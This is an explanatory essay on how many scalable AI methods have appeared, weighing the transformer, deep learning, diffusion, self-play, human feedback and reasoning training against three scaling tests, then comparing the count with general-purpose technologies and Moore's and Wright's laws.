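A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum post announcing the study, suggests that older comparisons gave lower numbers because researchers trained mixture-of-experts models on the amount of data that suits an ordinary transformer. A mixture-of-experts model needs more training tokens for each parameter it uses at a time, so training it this way underestimates its advantage. The commenter reads one set of results as showing that, when each model gets the right amount of data, the gain is about 3x for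 a model that uses one expert in eight and 6x for one that uses one in thirty-two.

If this objection is right, there were at least three scale-dependent changes, and small, constant improvements would account for an even smaller share of progress. That would weaken the case for a count of two but strengthen the claim that a few changes produced most of the progress.

### Better loss or better answers?

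All these gains are measured in loss, but users care about what a model can do. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, measured performance on tasks instead. It used one public training recipe and one public dataset to represent each period from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets. The models were then scored on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

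At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a gain of 12 and better recipes a gain of 3.7. The earliest dataset contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest used a trained classifier to select useful pages from a far larger collection. Every recipe used a transformer, so the study didn't measure the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers. Its modest gain for later recipes is consistent with what Gundlach and colleagues found.

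Better data may matter less for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so learning from junk data leaves less room for useful material, while a large model can learn both. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helps at small compute budgets but becomes harmful with enough compute. The researchers who ran the experiment also warn against dismissing the work on recipes. They think its main value was making larger training runs possible by preventing numerical failures and memory shortages. A test at one small compute budget can't detect that benefit.

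The falling cost of matching GPT-2 gives another rough comparison. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and Karpathy's nanochat matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this reduction could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient code and 8 from better data. These factors are informed guesses, chosen to show that the explanation is possible.

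Epoch AI concludes that better data and scale-dependent methods were both important, but that neither explains all the progress. Models had recently improved a great deal without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. Ho's own guess, covering data and all stages of training, is that efficiency rises about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 times. So the finding that two methods produced 88% of the gains applies to pre-training loss. Data, which counts as an ingredient under the three tests, probably accounts for a large part of the gains in task performance.

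### Reasoning training

Forethought considers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards probably the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years, but nobody has published a comparable measurement of its gain at different amounts of compute. The closest is an estimate, reported by Epoch AI, that early reasoning models had a gain of roughly 10 on difficult science and mathematics questions. That estimate covers only training and leaves out the extra compute a reasoning model uses each time it answers.

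The gain from reasoning training may well depend on scale, because a model learns from it only when some of its attempts succeed, and a very small model may almost never solve a hard problem. Epoch AI thinks this training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. If so, researchers could have tried the idea years earlier and thought it had failed.

The effect of reasoning training is hard to measure, even in principle, because this training comes last, after several other stages that also affect the result. It may also help most on problems unlike those in training, and Forethought knows of no agreed way to measure such generalisation. Including reasoning training in the count could raise the number of large changes again, but it is unclear how much this would reduce the transformer's share.

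### Why Q-learning levels off

Q-learning is a well-documented example of a method that has not scaled, at least on long tasks. It is a form of reinforcement learning in which a network learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each step, training moves the estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received and s′ is the situation it has reached. The maximum is over the actions a′ it could take next, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The network is therefore trained partly on its own estimates of future rewards.

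Q-learning is attractive because it can reuse old data. The methods that dominate the training of reasoning models need fresh attempts from the current model, which are easy to generate for text but take a lot of time and labor to collect with robots. Park (2025), in *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, notes that a robot could take many months to collect as many attempts as developers use to train a language model, with a person standing by to reset it. Methods that reuse data have taught a robot dog to walk in 20 minutes.

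The weakness is that errors in the guesses accumulate. If each step adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, an estimate made 1,000 steps before the end can be wrong by 10. More data doesn't necessarily help, because the targets are biased. In next-token prediction, by contrast, the target is a word that somebody wrote.

Park and colleagues tested this on simulated robot tasks that involved arranging cubes, solving puzzles and guiding a humanoid through a maze. The tasks could take more than 1,000 steps. The team removed most other difficulties by giving the programs exact information about their surroundings and data that covered everything they needed. Some datasets had a billion entries, about 1,000 times the usual size. None of the four standard algorithms they tried solved all the tasks, and performance often levelled off far below the best possible, even with larger models and longer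 training.

Shortening the chain of guesses was the only remedy that worked throughout. One simple version adds up the real rewards from several steps before using an estimate. With 50 steps at a time, a 1,000-step task has 20 links in its chain instead of 1,000. The success of this remedy is the best evidence for Park's diagnosis. The failures alone would be weaker evidence, because one of the four algorithms imitates its data and doesn't use Q-learning's targets. Park considers the available ways of shortening the chain partial solutions, because they reduce the problem only by a constant factor and it returns on longer tasks.

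Park's claim about Q-learning concerns depth, the ability to solve longer and harder tasks. He accepts that Q-learning can handle a larger number of tasks with a single model, which he calls width. So Q-learning may well pass a scaling test based on predictable gains across many short tasks and still fail one based on longer, harder tasks. This could explain why some earlier papers seem to disagree with him, such as "Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably" (2025) and "Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes" (2022), both listed in Gwern's online bibliography, the *'RL scaling' directory*. A later response, *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability*, found Park's distinction useful for judging the difficulty of tasks on the web and gave the same account of how the bias builds up.

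### Concentrated gains and rare methods

Scalable methods could be common even though a few of them produced most of the gains, because a compute-equivalent gain compares a new method with the one already in use. After researchers had adopted the transformer, a different architecture with an equally good scaling curve would have had a gain of 1 and added nothing to the total. If ten such architectures were possible in 2017, the first to be adopted would still have accounted for nearly all the measured gain. State-space models roughly match transformers on the same data, which suggests that more than one such architecture is possible.

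Park's examples support the same conclusion. Besides next-token prediction and diffusion, he lists contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell related examples from unrelated ones, and reinforcement learning on fresh data. These four examples are twice as many as 8VC named, although they are training objectives and several can use the same transformer architecture.

The concentration of progress in a few methods matters for forecasts, but people can draw opposite expectations from two cases. In the discussion under *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, one commenter argued that if two changes produced 91% of the progress, nobody can know what a third would do. Another replied that without more compute, the remaining improvements have all been small and may already be showing diminishing returns. Both views are reasonable, the second for researchers refining the transformer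 and the first if they find something to replace it.

Failures are also hard to count, because a method that levels off today may scale after one fix. Shortening the chain of guesses made Q-learning scale much better, and Park thinks a full solution may already exist that nobody has tested hard enough.

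## How many scalable methods appeared in the last ten and fifty years?

On the coarse count, one scalable method, the transformer, appeared between December 2016 and December 2026. Two appeared between 1976 and 2026, deep learning and the transformer. On the fine count, there were three in the ten years and four in the fifty.

The totals depend partly on how you date a method, so each candidate below has two dates. The first is when somebody published the method in roughly the form that later researchers built on. The second is when somebody showed that it worked at scale, usually with a result that made many others switch to it. The next three columns give the results of the three tests.

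| Candidate | Idea published | Shown at scale | Predictable over 1,000× compute | Several kinds of task | Lead at equal compute | Counted in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-tree search | 1952 | 1997 | partly | no | no | neither |
| Self-play | 1959 | 2017 | yes | no | unclear | neither |
| Backpropagation | 1986 | 2012 | see deep learning | see deep learning | see deep learning | part of deep learning |
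| Convolutional networks | 1989 | 2012 | see deep learning | see deep learning | see deep learning | part of deep learning |
| Deep learning | 1986 | 2012 | yes | yes | yes | both |
| LSTM | 1997 | 2016 | not shown | yes | no | neither |
| Diffusion | 2015 | 2020 | probably | yes | probably, for images | neither, but disputed |
| Transformer with pre-training | June 2017 | 2020 | yes | yes | yes | both |
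| Human feedback | June 2017 | 2022 | no | yes | no | fine only |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with longer reasoning | 2024 | 2024 | not yet shown | yes, if checkable | not measured | fine only |

### Search and self-play in games

Early chess programs combined a search function, which looked ahead through possible moves, with an evaluation function, which scored the resulting positions. Under the minimax rule, the program picks the highest score on its own turns and assumes the opponent will pick the lowest. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, so the idea is older than the fifty-year window. IBM's Deep Blue proved the design at scale when it beat Kasparov in 1997. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) puts Deep Blue's speed at over a hundred million positions a second.

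Extra compute adds very little depth to game-tree search. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking d moves ahead means examining about 35^d positions, and ten times the compute adds only about 0.65 of a move. In Go, with about 250 legal moves, it adds about 0.4. Deep Blue searched deeper by skipping unpromising lines, but people had to write the rules for skipping them by hand. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), giving brute-force search more compute fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess. Each game also needed its own evaluation function, so game-tree search fails the second test.

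In 2006, Monte Carlo tree search replaced exhaustive look-ahead with sampling. The program plays out some continuations, partly at random, and spends more time on the moves that have gone well so far. Plaat, who had learned the field through minimax, calls this a paradigm shift. Go programs became much stronger, but then stayed at roughly the level of a good amateur for years.

AlphaGo got past that level by adding neural networks, which suggested moves and estimated who would win. DeepMind published "Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search" in January 2016, and in March the program beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, learned only by playing against themselves. In self-play, the search finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network then trains to match those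 moves and to predict the winner, which gives the next search a better starting point. The basic idea is much older. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites Arthur Samuel's 1959 work on a checkers program that learned.

Self-play does well on the first test. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which AlphaZero's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose predictably with training compute. One of them, on the board game Hex, covered about six orders of magnitude. Self-play has more trouble with the second test. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with a single algorithm, but all three have a clear winner and rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, and self-play needed a good deal of redesign to work for StarCraft and poker. On the third test, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading chess program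 of the time, but they ran on such different hardware that we can't tell from the match which would win with equal compute.

David Silver, who led this research at DeepMind, would probably dispute the exclusion. Transformer reports that his new company raised over $1 billion to pursue systems that learn from experience and play, without imitating people. Karpathy draws nearly the opposite lesson in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. At OpenAI he worked on agents that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. They succeeded so rarely by trial and error that they had almost nothing to learn from. People now build such agents successfully, but on top of language models. That experience supports a "no" on the second test, at least for self-play without pre-training.

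### Deep learning and its parts

Backpropagation makes gradient descent practical. It starts from the error at a network's output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule from calculus to find how much each weight contributed. Nudging the weights one at a time would take a separate run for each, or a billion runs for a billion-parameter network. Backpropagation finds every weight's contribution in one backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. That gives the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the classic account, "Learning representations by back-propagating errors", in 1986.

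A convolutional network applies the same small filter to every part of an image, so an edge it has learned to recognise in one corner can be recognised anywhere. It also needs far fewer weights than a network that treats each position separately. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation to read handwritten digits ("Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition").

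AlexNet was also a convolutional network, but it had more layers, was trained on far more data using graphics processors, and used the simple non-fading function that Cohen considers the only idea in AI. Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described it in "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012). The correct label was missing from its top five for 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up in the competition.

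Deep learning passes all three tests. Zheng and colleagues cite work from 2017 that found power laws in image classification, and later work found similar laws in image generation and language. Researchers soon applied the same training procedure to speech and translation, usually with a separate network for each task, which the second test allows. Deep learning passes the third test easily because the rival vision systems relied on hand-designed features, so more compute could improve only the last stage, which learned to combine them.

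Backpropagation and convolutional networks don't get their own entries, for the same reason that mixture-of-experts counts as part of the transformer. Backpropagation produces results only through the networks it trains, and before 2012 those networks were mostly too shallow or too small to scale. Counting backpropagation and convolutional networks separately would add two to the fifty-year total and nothing to the ten-year total.

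The 1986 date is also debatable. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying algorithm in 1970, though not for neural networks, and Astral Codex Ten dates networks with several layers to 1967. If either counts as the origin of deep learning, the idea predates the fifty-year window, though its success came within it.

### From the LSTM to the transformer

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in "Long Short-Term Memory" (1997). It reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, with gates that learn what to store, erase and pass on. Because the memory can carry a value forward almost unchanged, the error signal can travel back across many tokens without fading. In 2016 Google rebuilt its translation service around LSTMs.

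*Deep Learning for Physicists* explains that an LSTM can't compute its state at one token until it has finished the token before. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore needs 1,000 steps in a row, and adding processors doesn't reduce that number. The LSTM fails the third test against the transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between them widens with compute.

A version of this table made in December 2016 would very likely have included the LSTM, which handled speech and text, beat earlier methods, and had no better rival yet. The count therefore includes only methods that have not been surpassed so far, and it could shrink if a new method outperformed the transformer by as much as the transformer outperformed the LSTM.

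Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the running memory altogether. A transformer compares every token directly with the others. For each token i, the network computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, which are all lists of numbers, and then updates the token with a weighted average:

new vector for token i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ ∝ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

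Here d is the number of entries in each query and key. If the query for the word "it" closely matches the key for "dog", then "dog" gets a large weight and contributes most to the new vector. The comparisons don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can do them at the same time, but doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons.

"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) reported a score of 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, over 2 points better than the previous best, and also applied the design to parsing English grammar. Researchers added large-scale pre-training in 2018, with BERT and the first GPT, and GPT-3 showed in 2020 that the design worked at scale. A stricter count could date the method from its first commercial success, ChatGPT in 2022, but all these dates fall within the last ten years.

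The transformer keeps its place even if other architectures can eventually reach the same point, because the third test compares how much compute each needs to get there, and LSTMs need far more than transformers. Some critics still question that place. James Betker, then at OpenAI, wrote in a 2023 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that nearly every large enough model converges to the same point when it trains on the same data for long enough, and he concluded that behaviour depends on the dataset alone. Morris's essay in Freethink makes a similar case.

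### Diffusion

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to an image in many small steps until nothing recognisable remains. The network learns to reverse one step at a time. It can then start from pure noise and gradually remove it to produce a new image.

*Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) dates diffusion models to 2015. They attracted little attention for five years because their images were poor. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), Ho, Jain and Abbeel produced the first high-quality images with this method by weighting the model's training errors differently. *Semantic Image Synthesis via Diffusion Models* (2022) describes how other researchers then used diffusion to surpass generative adversarial networks, the leading image generators of the time, which train two networks against each other.

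Diffusion easily passes the second test. *Conditional Generative Modeling for Images, 3D Animations, and Video* (2023) lists images, audio, video and 3D objects among the things diffusion can generate, and there are also diffusion language models. Diffusion probably passes the other two tests for images, although better image quality is weaker evidence than a comparison at equal compute. 8VC counts diffusion as one of only two designs that scale.

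Diffusion is left out of the coarse count because it fails the last condition, that most of the field goes on to build on the method. Most work on image and video generation builds on diffusion, but the leading language models still predict the next token, and many newer diffusion models use a transformer as their network. This is the closest call in the table, and a forecaster who cares about media generation rather than AI in general should include diffusion.

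### Human feedback

The 2017 version of human feedback came from Paul Christiano and colleagues, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of short clips instead of written answers, and the reward model gave each clip a score r to predict their choices. *B-Pref* (2021) sets out the formula, which in simplified form is:

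P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 1 point higher than B, there is a 73% chance that a person will choose A. If A scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. Much of the method's appeal is its low cost. Christiano's team estimated that 5,000 such judgements take about five hours of work, which costs $36 at the US minimum wage.

The date is less certain than most of the others. Morris knew of nothing earlier than OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, which the table treats as the proof at scale. The 2017 paper itself cites a formal framework for learning from preferences published in 2012. The 2017 date seems best because that paper combined preferences with deep learning in the form that language-model developers later adopted.

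### Reasoning training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model usually learns to write longer chains of reasoning, including checks on its own work. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced the first prominent example, o1, on 12 September 2024. On a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose smoothly with more training compute and with more time spent reasoning.

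This surprised much of the research community. As late as January 2025, *T1* (2025) cited three earlier studies in which reinforcement learning had scaled poorly and brought modest gains on hard reasoning.

The best public evidence on the first test comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training recipes and found that an S-shaped curve fitted better than a power law:

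R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved, R₀ is its starting value and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, ten times C_mid brings 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times brings 99%, so compute beyond that adds little. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with their best recipe and correctly predicted the next 50,000.

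This is impressive but falls short of the threshold, because the fits left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours and the curve therefore covers a factor of about 67, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. The ceiling may also be less serious than it looks, because the formula holds the model and the training problems fixed. A language model in pre-training would level off too if it were trained repeatedly on the same text. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model had a higher ceiling, and that some apparently minor changes also raised it. For example, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61.

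Other results are mixed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended two training runs to nearly twice the compute used for fitting. The predictions held up well in mathematics but were less reliable in coding and planning. Meta reports "smooth, predictable gains" from reinforcement learning on its Muse Spark model, with success on the training problems rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

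Zheng and colleagues extrapolated over a wider range of compute, but in a setting further from language. They trained agents in two video-game environments and predicted results at up to 100 times the compute of their fitted runs. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 240 Elo points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, a 224-point lead means beating the agent trained with a tenth of the compute about 78% of the time. But in the second game the best model size did not always grow with compute, and the team argues that no scaling law will hold for every environment. The first test can therefore be judged only for particular uses of reinforcement learning.

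A clear answer for language models may take years. Khatri and colleagues note that the compute for this stage grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3. But in *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI expects growth to slow to about fourfold a year once this stage takes a large share of the total budget. At that rate, a 1,000-fold increase would take about five years.

Nobody has settled the third test either. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that each token in pre-training can convey up to about 16 bits of information. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail verdict conveys at most one bit about an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. But DeepSeek spent only 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero as on pre-training, and it is hard to believe that spending the same compute on more pre-training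 would have taught the model to reason as well.

Researchers also disagree about whether this training teaches anything new. If a base model can already solve a problem in one of 1,000 attempts, training may only make that success more common. Cheng and colleagues found evidence for both sides. On most mathematics tests, the trained model did better than the base model with one attempt but worse when each had 1,024. On a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, training raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 samples. This doesn't prove that training created those strategies, because the base model might produce them if sampled more. The tests for a scalable method concern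 results, so training that only makes rare successes reliable could still pass them.

### How the totals move

The current totals are the same whether we date the methods by idea or by proof. They also stay the same if we move the ten-year window back a year, but they change if we move it forward.

| Window | Coarse, by idea | Coarse, by proof | Fine, by idea | Fine, by proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
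| December 2015 to December 2025 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| December 2016 to December 2026 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| December 2017 to December 2027, if nothing new appears | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1976 to 2026, or one year either way | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The papers on the transformer and human feedback both appeared in June 2017. A ten-year count by idea will therefore lose both after June 2027, and the coarse total will fall to zero. Dating the transformer to 2018, when researchers combined the design with pre-training, would keep it in the count for another year. Counting by proof at scale would keep it until 2030.

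The disputed entries change the counts more. Adding diffusion raises the coarse ten-year total to two if methods are dated by proof, but leaves it at one if they are dated by idea, because the idea dates from 2015, before the window opens. Adding self-play raises the total by proof by one if AlphaZero is the proof. If the proof is AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, self-play misses the current window by nine months, though it would have counted a year ago. Removing the transformer, following Betker's argument, reduces the coarse ten-year count to zero unless diffusion or self-play is added.

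Counting by proof, the coarse total for the ten years could reasonably be anywhere from zero to three. For the fifty years, it could be as low as one, if Cohen is right that deep learning contained the only real idea, or as high as four, if diffusion and self-play are included. Specialists will often count more. Plaat's history of game-playing programs, for example, describes several paradigm shifts in a field that has no entry here.

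The fine count can be challenged as too high. Human feedback fails two tests and reasoning training has yet to pass two, so applying the tests strictly gives the coarse count. Reasoning training could also be split into two methods, since o1 improved separately with more training and with more thinking time. They share an entry because the model learned to use the extra thinking time through the training.

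The methods in the fifty-year totals are also spaced very unevenly. Dated by proof, the four methods in the fine count fall in 2012, 2020, 2022 and 2024, after 36 years with none. Dated by idea, the methods have a 31-year gap between 1986 and 2017.

### Two candidates from 2026

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that the newest models use thinking time differently from o1. Suppose a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning on a problem during training. According to Tillman, the first reasoning models gained nothing from going beyond such a limit, but some recent ones keep improving at a million tokens or more, which he calls compute extrapolation. He sets the limit at the level per task that covers 99% of training compute, so that a few unusual problems don't distort the measure.

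Tillman thinks laboratories began to master this only within the last twelve months, and perhaps only in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can easily check its progress. The claim is hard to verify because outsiders can't see how much compute a laboratory used on each training problem. If it holds up, there would be a good case for giving longer reasoning its own entry.

The other candidate comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *China’s ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company's researchers have found a scaling law for how quickly AI agents improve by performing real-world tasks. It is too early to know whether most of the field will build on either candidate. Adding one would raise the fine ten-year total to four, and adding both would raise it to five.

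## What belongs in a count over the last thousand years?

The rules that gave two scalable AI methods for the last fifty years also give two for the last thousand, or four on the fine count. Some disputes about dates no longer affect the count, since deep learning falls within the longer window whether it began in 1967 or 1986. The first electronic computers date from the 1940s, so for about 920 of the thousand years nobody had a machine on which an AI method could scale.

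### Years without opportunity

Including the 920 years before electronic computing makes scalable methods look much rarer. Two methods in 1,000 years is one every 500 years, while two in the 80 years of electronic computing is one every 40.

Suppose astronomers had found no galaxies in the 600 years before the telescope and ten a year in the 400 years after it. That would make 4,000 galaxies in a thousand years, an average of four a year, but an astronomer with a telescope should expect to find about ten next year. The first 600 years are evidence only of how hard galaxies are to find without a telescope.

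Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* builds this principle into a method for forecasting AGI. Each year of research counts as a trial that might have produced AGI but didn't. The count begins at a "regime start-time", chosen so that failures before it provide very little evidence about the chance of success after it. Davidson mainly uses 1956, when the field of AI began at the Dartmouth conference. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors* explains that if nobody was seriously trying to build AGI before 1956, its absence until then isn't very informative.

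The opportunity to find scalable methods may have opened later than 1956. A method passes the first test only if somebody can run it over a 1,000-fold range of compute, and early computers could barely train a tiny network. Davidson also tries a start in 2000, roughly when the computing power needed to run a human brain became affordable. Other versions of Davidson's method avoid choosing a year by measuring effort instead of time. In these, a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or in the compute used for the largest AI system. The medieval centuries then add no trials, because they had no AI researchers or computers.

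The centuries before computers matter to a forecast if the next scalable method needs a machine that nobody has invented. The wait then includes the time it takes to invent that machine, and people went a very long time without computers. A forecaster who thinks present chips are good enough can ignore those centuries.

A thousand-year count is more useful for a wider class of inventions, one that somebody could have added to in 1450.

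### General-purpose technologies

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and makes many other inventions possible. (They often abbreviate the term to GPT, which is unrelated to the GPT in ChatGPT.) Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, give six characteristics. Such a technology develops alongside a cluster of supporting technologies, enables many others, helps to transform society, has no close substitutes, has a wide range of applications and starts out crude.

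Electricity shows how one invention can enable another. In a steam-powered factory, a central shaft drove all the machines, and those that needed the most power had to stand closest to it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order they used them. That helped make Ford's assembly line possible.

The same three economists had published a well-known list in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*. It has 24 entries (*Position*, 2023). Eight are older than the year 1000: domesticated plants, domesticated animals, ore smelting, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron and the water wheel. The other 16 are in the table.

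| Period | General-purpose technologies |
|---|---|
| 1000 to 1400 | none |
| 15th and 16th centuries | three-masted sailing ship, printing |
| Late 18th century | steam engine, factory system |
| 19th century | railways, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity |
| 20th century | motor vehicle, airplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology |
| 21st century | nanotechnology |

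The list has two entries from the first 750 years and 14 from the last 250. Some of that increase may come from dividing recent history more finely. Mass production and lean production are both ways of organising a factory, and a railway is partly an application of the steam engine. *Position* cites this nesting of technologies as a reason the class is hard to define.

A rough correction is to merge the entries that overlap most. Railways and steamships can go under steam, cars and airplanes under the internal combustion engine, mass and lean production under the factory system, and the internet under computers. That leaves nine entries, seven of them from the last 250 years. So splitting technologies into more entries inflates the total a good deal, but it doesn't explain why most of the entries are recent.

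Economists who require a larger change have much shorter lists. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) names steam power, electricity, and information and communications technology, with AI as a likely addition. Bekar and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars recognise only two or three since the industrial revolution, but prefer a longer list themselves because they want to model how such technologies overlap, compete and replace one another. That is a good reason for theoretical work, but it doesn't make the longer list a better basis for a count.

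They also give a stricter definition that requires a technology to have many uses, not just a single widespread use. It excludes printing, sailing ships, railways, motor vehicles and airplanes. The same logic would also exclude the iron steamship, leaving ten of the 16.

### Can anyone test the list?

In a review of *Economic Transformations*, Joel Mokyr (2006) asked why the book's list of general-purpose technologies included the wheel but not the pulley, the lever or the ball-bearing. The screw is also missing, though almost every mechanical device contains one. Mokyr also doubted whether "factory production" is a technique. On this reading, a general-purpose technology is a technique that works together with many others, and the reader must judge how many are enough.

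Bekar and colleagues reply that electricity, unlike screws and felt-tip pens, has no close substitutes. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject that test because nearly every technology on such lists has some substitute. For example, gas and electricity companies competed hard for household customers in the 1930s. Bekar and colleagues are still right about computers, which gas could not have powered directly, but their test then becomes a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question.

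Statistical tests haven't settled the matter either. Bekar and colleagues discuss a 2004 study of patents, which found that later inventions cited electrical patents less widely than chemical ones and concluded that electricity was not general-purpose. They point out that the inventor of a washing machine has no reason to cite a patent on electricity.

The need for hindsight is a more serious problem for counting. Cave and colleagues observe that a general-purpose technology looks narrow and specialised at first and only later turns out to be fundamental. According to Bekar and colleagues, the electronic computer clearly didn't qualify as one in 1950 but clearly did by 1990. Hydrogen fuel cells seemed to have the potential to qualify but never became efficient enough. A count therefore tends to miss recent technologies that will matter later, unless its compilers guess. Lipsey, Carlaw and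 Bekar guessed in 2005, when they listed nanotechnology under the twenty-first century.

Judgments about whether AI is general-purpose have already changed. In 2023, *Position* found it hard to apply the term to language models, partly because few fields used them widely. *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that AI meets all three of its conditions for the term, although these are looser than those in *Position* and cover more than language models.

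Important inventions can also fall outside the class of general-purpose technologies. Nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that few people consider them general-purpose. The laser qualifies under the six characteristics of Bekar and colleagues, though it wasn't on the 2005 list. They say it didn't disrupt the economy as most general-purpose technologies do, because it fitted into the existing structure.

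Exact dates matter less in a long window. Historians disagree about whether electricity became practical with the dynamo, the steam turbine or something else, and Bekar and colleagues now say that such technologies rarely have one definite date. A fifty-year error in dating electricity doesn't change a thousand-year count, whereas a few months decided whether AlphaGo was included in the ten-year count.

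### Moore's law and Wright's law

The second way to widen the class is to look for technologies that improved predictably over a very large range. In its original form, Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers now use the name for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time:

cost = a × e^(−mt)

Here t is time in years, a is the starting cost and m is the rate of decline.

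Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of airplane manufacturing by Theodore Wright. It relates cost to experience:

cost = b × x^(−w)

Here x is the total number of units manufacturers have made, b is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how quickly they learn. If w is 1/3, each doubling of x cuts the cost by about 21%. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) cites Ford's Model T as a car whose costs followed the law quite well.

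Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these laws on 62 technologies, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each law to the data up to a past date and compared its forecast with what happened next. Wright's law did best, and Moore's was close behind. A third law, in which cost depends only on how many units manufacturers make each year, did worse over short periods. That suggests manufacturers learn from experience as well as saving money by producing in bulk.

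The two leading laws performed almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose total production grows as e^(gt) while cost falls as e^(−mt). Then

cost ∝ x^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with w equal to m/g. If m is 0.1 and g is 0.3, w is 1/3. The laws give different forecasts only when production speeds up or slows down. If factories suddenly made solar panels much faster, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost and Moore's law would predict no change. Nagy's team had too few such cases to decide between them. In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found Wright's law only slightly ahead, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction.

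Steady improvement is therefore not rare. Nagy and colleagues found exponential improvement in technologies as ordinary as brewing beer, though they quote Bill Gates as saying that it is rare. Improvement as fast as that of computer hardware is unusual, however.

### How many technologies improved a thousandfold?

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) examined the costs of 66 technologies and found no statistically significant improvement in 13 of them. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and nuclear electricity became more expensive. Most of the rest, including dozens of industrial chemicals, became cheaper by 10% a year or less.

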